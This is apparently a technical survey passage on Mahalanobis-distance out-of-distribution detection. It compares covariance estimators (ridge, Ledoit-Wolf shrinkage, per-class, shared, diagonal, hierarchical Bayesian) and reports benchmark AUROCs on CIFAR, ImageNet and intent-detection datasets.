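Multiplying every distance by the same number would not change the ranking of inputs, so inflation alone does not lower the AUROC. But it makes a threshold chosen on the training data unusable, so the threshold has to come from held-out data. No training embedding can have a squared distance above $(n-1)^2/n$, which is 1,298 for 1,300 examples. The squared distances of new images from the same class average 1,884, with a standard deviation of about 150, so a detector with a threshold chosen on the training data would reject practically all of them.

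Held-out data cannot correct for differences in class size. In 768 dimensions, new members of a class with 900 training images would have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 5,300 from the class mean, nearly three times the average for a class with 1,300. The smallest ImageNet classes have only 732 images, fewer than the number of dimensions, so their covariance matrices have no inverse.

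Estimation error also increases the noise in the distances more than it increases the gap between a class and OOD examples. If an OOD cloud has the same covariance as a class but a slightly shifted mean, then for large $n$ and $D$, estimating the covariance multiplies the average gap in squared distance by $(1-D/n)^{-1}$ and the standard deviation of the squared distances by $(1-D/n)^{-3/2}$. The gap in standard deviations is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-D/n}$. A shift that would give an AUROC of 0.90 with the true covariance gives about 0.79 with 1,300 examples in 768 dimensions, and about 0.89 with 5,000 examples in 512.

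### The 2022 simulations

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated in-distribution data from a Gaussian with unit variance in 2,000 dimensions, close to the size of a ResNet-101 embedding. They fitted a covariance to 5,000 examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has per class, and concluded that nearby OOD data are indistinguishable from known data in this setting. An input needed a distance (not squared) above about 62 to stand out. With 20,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 50, closer to the average distance of 45 under the true covariance.

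Their measure of separation exaggerates the benefit of more training data. It divides the difference between two average distances by the standard error of that difference. For OOD data shifted by 8 units, the measure rose from 39 with 5,000 training examples to 154 with 50,000. But the test sets also grew, which shrank the standard error. After correcting for test set size, the gap rises from about 0.55 to 0.69 combined standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC rising from roughly 0.71 to 0.75. Even the true covariance would give an AUROC of only about 0.76.

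Most of the difficulty in that example therefore comes from the dimension itself. A shift of 8 adds 64 to the average squared distance, which is about one standard deviation (63) of the squared distances of genuine members. A shift of 32 adds 1,024, which is easy to detect at either sample size.

Another of their simulations shows that a full covariance can also detect a difference in correlations. When 1,000 of the in-distribution features had correlations of 0.5 and the OOD features had none, the separation for the same shift of 8 rose from 95 to 1,278, with 20,000 examples in both cases. A diagonal covariance would have missed the difference in correlations because every feature had the same variance in both groups.

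Maciejewski and colleagues also compared a shared covariance with the local outlier factor, which measures how sparse the data are around a point relative to its neighbours. With two classes of 1,000 examples each in 2,000 dimensions, the shared covariance did no better than guessing, while the local outlier factor had an AUROC above 0.8. This test is close to the worst case for a full covariance because it has as many dimensions as examples. It also favours methods based on ordinary distance because the true covariance was spherical. With 10,000 examples per class, the gap between the two methods was much smaller.

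No type of covariance was best in every case on real networks. The table gives AUROCs for 2,048-dimensional embeddings from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,664-dimensional embeddings from a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100.

| Covariance | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.930 | 0.874 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
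| Diagonal, per-class | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.698 |
| Full, shared | 0.911 | 0.782 | 0.818 | 0.657 |
| Full, per-class | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.694 |

The spherical covariance, which requires no estimation beyond the means, did best on both near-OOD tests. But estimation error cannot fully explain the results, because the shared full covariance did worst on both tests even though it was estimated from 50,000 images. For CIFAR-10, each per-class covariance was estimated from a tenth as many images, yet using per-class covariances scored 0.859, compared with 0.782 for the shared covariance.

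The distances themselves do show the inflation. On CIFAR-10, the separation between training and test images of the same class averaged 40 with per-class full covariances and about 9 with each of the other three methods. Ordinary distance uses no estimated covariance, so its separation of about 9 must come from the network, which places training images closer to their class means than test images.

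### Adding a ridge

The simplest fix is to add a ridge, a small multiple $\varepsilon I$ of the identity, to the sample covariance, as most implementations already do. *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) groups the ridge with methods that keep the sample covariance's eigenvectors and change only its eigenvalues. The ridge raises every eigenvalue by $\varepsilon$, which hardly affects the large ones and keeps the small ones at or above $\varepsilon$.

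In directions that the examples do not span, $\varepsilon$ alone determines how strongly a deviation affects the score. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the score more stable but hides real differences between low-variance directions.

### Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf calculate how far to pull the estimate toward a sphere. If $S$ is the sample covariance and $m$ the average of the true variances, their estimate approximates

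$$\Sigma^* = \rho\, m I + (1-\rho)\,S, \qquad \rho = \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

where $b^2$ is the expected squared error of $S$ and $a^2$ is the squared difference between the true covariance and the sphere $mI$. The weight $\rho$ is large if the sample is small or the true covariance is nearly spherical. It is also the share of the expected squared error that shrinkage removes. All these quantities depend on the unknown true covariance, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate them from the data.

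If half of 512 directions have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the best weight on the spherical covariance for Gaussian data is about 0.80 with 500 examples, 0.29 with 5,000 and 0.04 with 50,000.

The formula minimises error in the covariance, but the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse, so the error matters most where the true variance is tiny. With an average variance of 1 and a weight of 0.04, a direction with a true variance of 0.01 is estimated at about 0.05, so a squared deviation along it counts a fifth as much as it should. An OOD input that differs only in such directions becomes harder to detect.

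Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, correct the eigenvalues more flexibly than linear shrinkage does. They note that the linear formula already captures most of the possible gain if there are many dimensions per example or the true variances are similar. Detectors still use the linear version, and *MM++* (2026) applies it even to a shared covariance. For very small samples, the few-shot classifier *DEFTS* (2026) blends its shared covariance with a spherical one and then inflates the estimate again, because the covariance proved highly unstable at two examples per class.

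### A test on chatbot requests

Talur and colleagues tested these corrections on intent detection, where a chatbot must detect requests it was not built to handle. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, on five or ten examples of each known intent. They scored new requests by Mahalanobis distance, using one covariance shared by all intents. They repeated each experiment 20 times with new examples.

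On the ROSTD dataset, poor results came mostly from estimating the covariance on too few examples, rather than from the encoder. An encoder fine-tuned on five examples per intent had an AUROC of 0.850 with a covariance estimated from 60 examples. With a covariance estimated from about 30,000 examples, an encoder trained in the same way reached 0.989, and FPR95 fell from 75% to 5%. The AUROC rose steeply up to about 400 examples and only modestly after that.

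The next table compares the plain estimate (inverted with the pseudoinverse where necessary), a diagonal covariance, and an estimate with 10% shrinkage toward a sphere. ROSTD-coarse merges ROSTD's intents into three.

| Dataset | Examples per intent | Examples in total | Plain | Diagonal | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 5 | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
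| ROSTD-coarse | 10 | 30 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 |
| SNIPS | 10 | 50 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

The corrections' advantage at five examples per intent decreases with more data. The advantage of shrinkage falls from 0.235 with 15 examples in total to zero with 1,500. With 1,500 examples, the diagonal covariance is slightly worse than the plain one. The amount of shrinkage hardly mattered, since the Ledoit-Wolf weight gave almost the same results as the fixed 10%.

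A covariance estimated from 750 examples still has no inverse in 768 dimensions, but the plain estimate did almost as well as the others at that size. A singular covariance therefore does not by itself make the score poor. The embeddings probably vary mainly in a few hundred directions or fewer, which would explain both this result and why the curve flattened at 400 examples. The gains over other kinds of score were small. At five examples per intent on ROSTD, shrinkage reached 0.944 and an energy score from the classifier's outputs reached 0.939, a difference well within the variation between runs.

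### Between per-class, shared and spherical

Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis makes the choice of covariance continuous. One weight, $\lambda$, moves each class's covariance toward the shared one, and a second, $\gamma$, moves the result toward a sphere:

$$\Sigma_k(\lambda) = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,n_k\Sigma_k + \lambda N\Sigma}{(1-\lambda)\,n_k + \lambda N}, \qquad \Sigma_k(\lambda,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_k(\lambda) + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_k(\lambda)}{D}\,I.$$

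| | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | Full, per-class | Spherical, per-class |
| $\lambda=1$ | Full, shared | Spherical, shared |

The first formula weights each covariance by the number of examples used to estimate it, so even a small $\lambda$ can give the shared covariance a large weight. With a thousand equal-sized classes, $\lambda=0.001$ already gives it half the weight.

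Friedman tested the method on simulated data with 40 training examples in three classes. In one test with 40 dimensions, the classes had the same mean and differed only in their elongated covariances. The method mislabelled 12% of new points, compared with 43% for per-class covariances and 63% for a shared one. In the least favourable test, all classes shared one elongated covariance, and their means differed mainly in its low-variance directions. With 20 dimensions, the method mislabelled 27% of new points, compared with 24% for a shared covariance, because shrinking toward a sphere gives less weight to the directions that separate the classes.

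The method has two weights, which Friedman chose by minimizing cross-validated classification error. This error is a doubtful guide for OOD detection, since very different covariances can give the same labels. One can instead choose the weights that maximize the log density of held-out in-distribution embeddings, which requires no OOD data, although a better density does not guarantee better detection.

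### Dropping the correlations

A diagonal covariance needs far fewer examples because it estimates each variance separately. The factor $(n-1)/(n-D-2)$ becomes $(n-1)/(n-3)$, which does not depend on the dimension. For an ImageNet class, the expected squared distance of a new input falls from 1,884 to about 770, as low as with a shared full covariance.

A score based on a diagonal covariance ignores correlations. Take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared distance of 8 under the diagonal covariance. Under the full covariance, the squared distance is 4.1 for (2, 2), which is unremarkable, and 160 for (2, −2). Whether the diagonal covariance is the better choice depends on the dimension. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025), a hierarchical model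 with full covariances stopped improving at 128 dimensions, while diagonal versions did considerably better.

### Pooling when some classes are rare

Pooling helps rare classes most, because they have the fewest examples. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, studied versions of CIFAR in which some classes have many images and others only a few. They tested pooling together with scaling every embedding to length 1, because an embedding's length depended on how common its class was. The table gives AUROCs for a classifier with simple training.

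| Embeddings | Covariance | CIFAR-10, unbalanced | CIFAR-100, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Per-class | 0.465 | 0.504 |
| Original | Shared | 0.454 | 0.548 |
| Length 1 | Per-class | 0.777 | 0.720 |
| Length 1 | Shared | 0.857 | 0.784 |

Pooling the covariances without rescaling the embeddings left both scores near chance. On rescaled embeddings, pooling raised them by 0.080 and 0.064. However, the shared covariance did worse than per-class covariances on the rescaled CIFAR-10 embeddings for two of the seven classifiers trained without extra OOD data. On CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images, it did better for all seven.

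### Reducing the dimension first

The remaining option is to lower $D$ until each class has enough examples. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) averaged neighbouring values in large layers and applied principal component analysis, keeping 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions. They then fitted a shared covariance, per-class covariances, or a Gaussian mixture for each class, and scored inputs by log-likelihood.

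One study tested three layers in each of three networks, one trained on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. Across the six pairs of network and OOD dataset, replacing a shared covariance with per-class ones raised the AUROC by an average of 0.014 in the outermost layer, 0.055 in the next and 0.073 in the innermost. The largest gain was on SVHN, in the innermost layer of a DenseNet, where the AUROC rose from 0.511 to 0.781. Giving each class a mixture instead of one Gaussian did not consistently improve the results further, and it requires estimating more covariances from the same data.

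These results show that per-class covariances can work well after the reduction. Ahuja and colleagues did not report the same models without it, so we can't tell whether the reduction was responsible. The figures for the two inner ResNet layers are almost identical, so they may not be independent evidence.

Discarding dimensions assumes that OOD inputs will differ from the training data in the dimensions that remain. The discarded directions have little variance in the training data, so even a small deviation along them would have produced a large Mahalanobis distance, but it no longer affects the score.

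*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) removed the low-variance directions from a shared covariance, keeping 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, and tested the resulting score on three pretrained image encoders from the CLIP family. The score beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The average gain on ImageNet was 0.023 for near OOD and 0.060 for far OOD, but it was never much above 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a set of medical images.

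Estimation error cannot explain the gain on ImageNet, because the shared covariance there is estimated from more than a million images and has at most 768 dimensions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu attribute the gain to features that the encoder learned for other images and that barely vary on the new dataset. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies those features no matter how precisely their variance is estimated.

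## Do per-class covariances beat a shared one on image benchmarks?

Pooling the classes nearly removes the estimation error, but it assumes that their covariances are similar. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Cowan and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet and compared shared and per-class covariances on the three OpenOOD benchmarks. A full covariance for each class did slightly better than a shared one on CIFAR-10, slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and much worse on ImageNet.

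### Do class covariances really differ?

Sample covariances always differ a little, even if the true ones are equal. To measure the difference between two of them, Linderman and colleagues used the Förstner-Moonen distance,

$$\delta(\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\log \lambda_i)^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$. The distance is zero for equal matrices. In one dimension it is the absolute log of the ratio of the variances, and in 128 dimensions doubling every variance gives a distance of 7.8.

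They embedded ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768-dimensional embeddings, and kept the 128 leading principal components. They then computed the distance between every pair of the 1,000 class covariances. For comparison, they drew 1,000 matrices from the Wishart distribution, which describes the sample covariances of Gaussian data when every class has the same true covariance. With about 1,300 examples per class, sampling noise alone puts two such matrices roughly 5 apart, and the distances between the real class covariances were systematically larger.

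This is good evidence that the covariances differ, although heavy tails in the data could cause some of the excess. Sample covariances of heavy-tailed data vary more than the Wishart distribution predicts, even if the true covariances are equal.

A class with above-average variance in one direction tends to have above-average variance in nearly all directions, so the classes differ a great deal in overall variance.

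### The probability of an unseen class

The models in the comparison are Dirichlet process mixtures, which have no fixed number of classes. A new embedding $z$ therefore always has some probability of coming from a class that is missing from the training data. Write $Z_k$ for the training embeddings of class $k$ and $N_k$ for their number. The probabilities are proportional to

$$N_k\, p(z \mid Z_k) \ \text{ for known class } k, \qquad \alpha\, p(z) \ \text{ for an unseen class.}$$

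The density $p(z \mid Z_k)$ averages over the means and covariances that are plausible for class $k$ given its examples, while $p(z)$ averages over those that the prior allows for a class with no examples. The user sets $\alpha$, and a larger value makes unseen classes more probable.

Suppose there are two classes of 100 examples each. At some embedding, the first class has a density of 0.001, the second has a density near zero, and $p(z)$ is 0.01. With $\alpha=1$, the known classes have a total weight of 0.1 and an unseen class has a weight of 0.01, so the probability of an unseen class is 9%. With $\alpha=10$, that probability is 50%.

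Changing $\alpha$ does not change the ranking of inputs. If $\bar N$ is the average class size, the log-odds that $z$ belongs to an unseen class are

$$S(z) + \log\frac{\alpha}{\bar N}, \qquad S(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{\bar N}\,\frac{p(z \mid Z_k)}{p(z)}.$$

The OOD score is $S(z)$, and $\alpha$ only moves the threshold. The score is a density ratio of the kind Le Lan and Dinh recommend, and the prior over classes supplies the background density.

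### With a shared covariance, the score is almost relative Mahalanobis distance

In the simplest version, all classes have the same known covariance $\Sigma$, and the prior for their means is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $B$. If each class has many examples, the two densities are approximately

$$p(z \mid Z_k) \approx \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma), \qquad p(z) = \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_0, B + \Sigma).$$

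Relative Mahalanobis distance also compares each class with a broad background Gaussian, whose covariance $\Sigma_0$ is that of all the training embeddings. Linderman and colleagues prove that the two scores nearly agree under these conditions:

- The data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- All $K$ classes have the same covariance and the same number of examples, and that number is large enough.
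- The class means come from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_0$, and the prior uses the same matrix, so $B=\Sigma_0$.
- In every direction, the variance within classes is small enough compared with the variance in $\Sigma_0$.

Then for any small $\delta$, with probability as close to one as desired,

$$\left|\,S(z) - \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{relative}}(z) - c\,\right| < \delta + \log K,$$

where $c$ is the same for every input. The $\log K$ is again the limit on the difference between summing over the classes and taking only the best one.

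The last condition cannot hold on CIFAR-10, where all the variance is within classes in at least 503 of the 512 directions. The two scores still agree there because the CIFAR experiments used the covariance of the class means as $B$. Adding the within-class covariance to $B$ gives $\Sigma_0$, the same background that relative Mahalanobis distance uses. After preprocessing, the AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 0.0001 on all twelve CIFAR comparisons.

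On ImageNet, Linderman and colleagues set $B$ to the covariance of all the data because this improved the shared model's performance. The background then includes the spread within classes twice, and the shared model agrees slightly less closely with relative Mahalanobis distance. The shared model has an AUROC of 0.793 on near OOD data and 0.927 on far OOD data, compared with 0.800 and 0.926 for relative Mahalanobis distance.

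### Letting the classes differ

The other versions give each class its own covariance, but the prior pulls these covariances toward the shared one. In the full version, a class with sample covariance $\Sigma_k$ has an estimated covariance of about

$$\frac{m\,\Sigma + N_k \Sigma_k}{m + N_k}.$$

The prior therefore acts like $m$ extra examples drawn from a distribution with the shared covariance. If $m$ is 1,000, the shared covariance has 43% of the weight for a class with 1,300 examples and 67% for a class with 500. The model approaches a single shared covariance as $m$ grows and independent classes as $m$ shrinks.

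This is the same blend as in the first step of Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis, but Linderman and colleagues choose the weight differently. They use expectation-maximization to find the $m$ that makes the training embeddings most probable, averaged over all the covariances that the prior allows. This takes about ten rounds and needs no OOD data. Each class's density becomes a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian because the class's true covariance remains uncertain.

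The full version has one prior strength, $m$, for all directions, even if the classes differ greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others. The diagonal version fits a separate prior strength for each coordinate and gives each class its own variances but no correlations. Before fitting it, Linderman and colleagues rescale the embeddings so that their overall covariance is the identity, then rotate them so that the shared within-class covariance is diagonal. The diagonal version therefore keeps the correlations that all classes share and drops only those specific to individual classes, which makes it much less restrictive than a diagonal covariance on the encoder's original coordinates.

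The coupled diagonal version adds one scale factor per class to capture differences in overall variance. If a class has twice the average variance in most coordinates, the prior for its remaining variances also shifts to twice the average. The estimates no longer have a closed form, but averaging over a grid of possible values is easy because each class has only one scale factor.

### Simulated classes

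In simulations, the method works when its assumptions hold. Linderman and colleagues generated ten classes in two dimensions, with 20 training examples each, and controlled how much the class covariances varied. When the covariances varied widely, all the hierarchical versions beat relative Mahalanobis distance, the full version by the most. The advantage disappeared as the covariances became more alike.

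Another simulation varied the number of examples per class while keeping the class covariances very different. Relative Mahalanobis distance with a separately estimated covariance for each class did well only when each class had enough examples. The hierarchical models did substantially better when classes were small, but their advantage shrank as class size increased.

These conditions strongly favour the full version. The training classes came from the model it assumes, and the OOD points came from that model's distribution for unseen classes. The data also had only two dimensions, which limits the estimation errors that arise in 512 or 768.

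### Results on OpenOOD

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the encoders were ResNet-18 classifiers with 512-dimensional embeddings, and the results are averages over three training runs. For ImageNet, the encoder was the same ViT-B/16 as before, with all 768 dimensions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the near and far OOD datasets of each benchmark. The last four rows are Dirichlet process mixtures.

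| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.758 | 0.863 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Shared full | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.927 |
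| Per-class full | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| Per-class diagonal | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.909 |
| Per-class coupled diagonal | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.907 |

On CIFAR-10, the full per-class model scores about 0.01 higher than the shared one on both near and far OOD data. On ImageNet, it scores 0.086 lower than the shared model on near OOD data, where it also does worse than the top softmax probability, and 0.064 lower on far OOD data. The coupled diagonal version scores highest on ImageNet's near OOD data but 0.020 below the shared model on far OOD data.

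The models rank differently on classification than on OOD detection. On ImageNet, the full per-class model classifies 76.8% of test images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the shared model. The two diagonal versions are the best detectors of near OOD data but classify only 76.5% correctly. On CIFAR-100, the full per-class model classifies slightly better than the shared one, at 76.6% against 76.1%, but detects worse. This is the opposite of Iwata and Kumagai's conclusion that detection needs per-class full covariances more than classification does.

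### Differences between test sets

On CIFAR-10, the full per-class model beats the shared one on all six OOD datasets, with margins from 0.004 on Places365 (photographs of scenes) to 0.022 on Textures. The near-OOD advantage is fairly large compared with the standard deviation between training runs, which is 0.002 to 0.003.

The far-OOD advantage depends on the preprocessing. On the original ResNet-18 embeddings, the shared model reaches 0.932 on far data and the full per-class model 0.929. An invertible linear map should not change the scores of a model with a shared full covariance, so the preprocessing probably makes a difference because it discards directions with almost no variance. The near-OOD advantage remains without preprocessing, at 0.904 against 0.895.

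The results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. The full per-class model does better on the handwritten digits of MNIST (0.821 against 0.798), but the standard deviations between training runs are about 0.02. It does worse on the other five datasets. The clearest loss is on Places365 (0.788 against 0.834), where training runs differ by less than 0.005.

The ImageNet results separate the models more clearly:

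| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.728 | 0.873 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.894 |
| Shared full | 0.718 | 0.868 | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.897 |
| Per-class full | 0.628 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| Per-class diagonal | 0.739 | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.908 | 0.864 |
| Per-class coupled diagonal | 0.745 | 0.875 | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.860 |

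The full per-class model does worse on every dataset. The coupled diagonal model's near-OOD advantage over relative Mahalanobis distance comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, which contains many ImageNet objects. The gain is 0.017 there and only 0.002 on the cleaner NINCO. The advantage also depends on rotating the embeddings before fitting. Without the rotation, the coupled diagonal model's near-OOD AUROC is 0.795, compared with 0.800 for relative Mahalanobis distance.

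An earlier comparison, *Are all outliers alike?* (2021), also found that the better covariance depends on the test set. It used plain Mahalanobis distances, with no prior linking the classes. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the shared covariance did better on SVHN (0.971 against 0.952), while per-class covariances did better on LSUN, a set of scene photographs (0.938 against 0.912). Per-class covariances did better in six of nine combinations of network, training data and OOD data.

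### Does the number of examples per dimension explain the pattern?

If estimation error were the whole explanation, the full per-class model would do worst where it has the fewest examples per dimension.

| Training data | Examples per class | Dimensions | Examples per dimension | Per-class full minus shared, near | Per-class full minus shared, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 9.8 | +0.008 | +0.011 |
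| ImageNet | about 1,300 | 768 | 1.7 | −0.086 | −0.064 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 1.0 | −0.010 | −0.018 |

The results only partly track the number of examples per dimension. Per-class covariances win only on CIFAR-10, which has by far the most examples per dimension, but their large loss is on ImageNet, not CIFAR-100. The prior may have limited the loss on CIFAR-100 by pulling the covariances of its small classes strongly toward the shared one. ImageNet also has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, so an OOD input has more chances to fall close to a class whose covariance is badly estimated. Three results cannot separate these explanations, because both the number of classes and the encoder differ across benchmarks.

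The full version also has a different background density from the shared one, which complicates the comparison. It assumes that class means spread out most in the directions where individual classes vary most, so its background is an enlarged copy of the within-class covariance, with heavier tails. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, relative Mahalanobis distance cancels the deviation completely, while the full version's background cancels only about half of it if the enlarged copy has twice the within-class variance. The diagonal versions avoid this because they fit the spread of the class means separately in each coordinate.

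The plain Mahalanobis score subtracts no background, so it gives a rough idea of how much the background matters. On ImageNet it reaches 0.790 on near-OOD data, almost as high as the shared model, so the background is unlikely to explain the full per-class model's fall to 0.707. On CIFAR-100 the plain score reaches 0.589 and the relative score 0.802, so the background matters a great deal there, and a poor one may be obscuring a benefit from per-class covariances.

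Linderman and colleagues provide better evidence for estimation error, because they kept the images and the encoder the same and projected the ImageNet embeddings onto different numbers of principal components. The full per-class model's detection stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, where each class has about ten examples per dimension, roughly as many as on CIFAR-10. That is also close to the eleven examples per dimension needed to keep an unregularised distance from being inflated by 10% or more. The diagonal version beat the shared model on near OOD data at every dimension tested, but on far OOD data only at lower dimensions.

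Linderman and colleagues suspect that the prior is also part of the problem, because a single strength parameter may be too crude in hundreds of dimensions. They suggest covariances made of a diagonal matrix plus a few correlated directions, which would have far fewer parameters than full ones.

Unbalanced data worsen the shortage of examples for rare classes. On unbalanced CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues measured the effective rank of the covariances, which is roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variance. The median over four classifiers was about 3.3 for per-class covariances on the original embeddings, and 115.5 for a shared covariance on embeddings scaled to length 1. Better-supported covariances usually improved detection. For classifiers trained with extra OOD data on unbalanced CIFAR-10, switching from per-class to shared covariances on the scaled embeddings raised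 the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.048 in three cases and lowered it by 0.039 in the fourth.

### Separate covariances for groups of classes

A compromise is to give each group of similar classes its own covariance, which leaves more examples for each estimate. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested this on frozen encoders trained to match images with text. They merged the classes into four groups according to the similarity of their names' text embeddings, and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group mean.

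The detector SMAP estimates a separate covariance for each group, while RCAP pools the groups into one. Both use the same shrinkage toward a spherical covariance and add the same term based on an automatically generated caption, so the covariance is the only difference between their scores. The table gives AUROCs for four general-purpose encoders. The natural-image columns average results over four OOD datasets, with 100 ImageNet classes as training data. In the tissue columns, five types of colorectal tissue are in-distribution and three others are OOD. CRC-VAL contains the same tissue types as NCT-CRC, but from different patients and scanners.

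| Encoder | Natural images, pooled | Natural images, per group | NCT-CRC, pooled | NCT-CRC, per group | CRC-VAL, pooled | CRC-VAL, per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.689 | 0.680 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.834 |
| SigLIP | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.799 | 0.857 | Not tested | Not tested |

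Per-class covariances never helped on natural images, although they reduced performance by at most 0.005 on any dataset. They helped in most cases on tissue images, improving performance by as much as 0.058. They also did slightly better on a third tissue dataset, of gastric cancer, but both detectors were close to chance there.

Wisell and Sekeh also tested GMAP, a per-class mixture with a different form of caption term. On these four encoders, its AUROC was never higher than that of the ordinary Mahalanobis score with class means and a shared covariance, and was at most 0.010 lower. The ordinary score has no caption term, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariance.

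The results for natural images and tissue probably differ because of what each group contains. With five tissue types merged into four groups, only one group contains two classes, so the separate covariances are almost per-class. NCT-CRC has 100,000 image patches in nine tissue classes, so each group probably had many more examples than the 512 or 768 dimensions. CIFAR-10 also has few classes and plenty of data for each. On natural images, a group contains 25 classes on average, and its covariance mixes the spread within classes with the distances between them. Those results are therefore weak evidence about whether individual ImageNet classes need their own covariances.

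## Why does the same score work on one pretrained encoder and fail on another?

The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of covariance. SwinV2-B and ViT-B/16 are image encoders trained first on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet-1K. SwinV2-B is the better classifier, with an accuracy of 87.1% against 84.5%. But with Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score and NINCO as the OOD data, its FPR95 is worse, at 58.2% against 31.3%. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace much of this difference to the length (Euclidean norm) of the embeddings. As a remedy, they divide every embedding by its length before estimating the class means and the shared covariance, and do the same to each new input.

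### Gaussian embeddings should have similar lengths

If embeddings follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their squared length has

$$\text{mean } \|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma, \qquad \text{variance } 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu.$$

SwinV2-B embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. If they had a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, their squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so nearly all of them would have a length between 30 and 34.

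Embedding lengths can vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance. To allow for this, Müller and Hein drew artificial embeddings from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with the real ones. The artificial lengths varied little, while the real ones varied far more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. The ViT-B/16 that did well on NINCO came close to the Gaussian prediction. It was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Three other versions of ViT-B/16, trained differently, showed the same problem as SwinV2-B.

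The excess variation between classes indicates that their covariances differ. For any distribution, the average squared length of a class's embeddings is $\|\mu_k\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_k$. The artificial embeddings have the same class means but use the shared covariance, so their average is $\|\mu_k\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. So if a class's real embeddings have a larger average squared length than its artificial ones, its total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_k$ is larger than the shared value $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$.

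### Short embeddings look familiar

On SwinV2-B, longer embeddings got higher OOD scores, whether they came from ImageNet or NINCO. Müller and Hein then multiplied the length of every NINCO embedding by a constant and left the ImageNet embeddings unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector flagged every NINCO image as OOD. It flagged none at half the length, and none when they shrank every NINCO embedding to the zero vector.

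The last result is counterintuitive, but it follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space. A typical class member has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,024 from its own class mean. The zero vector will score as more normal than a typical class member unless it is more than 32 standard deviations from every class mean.

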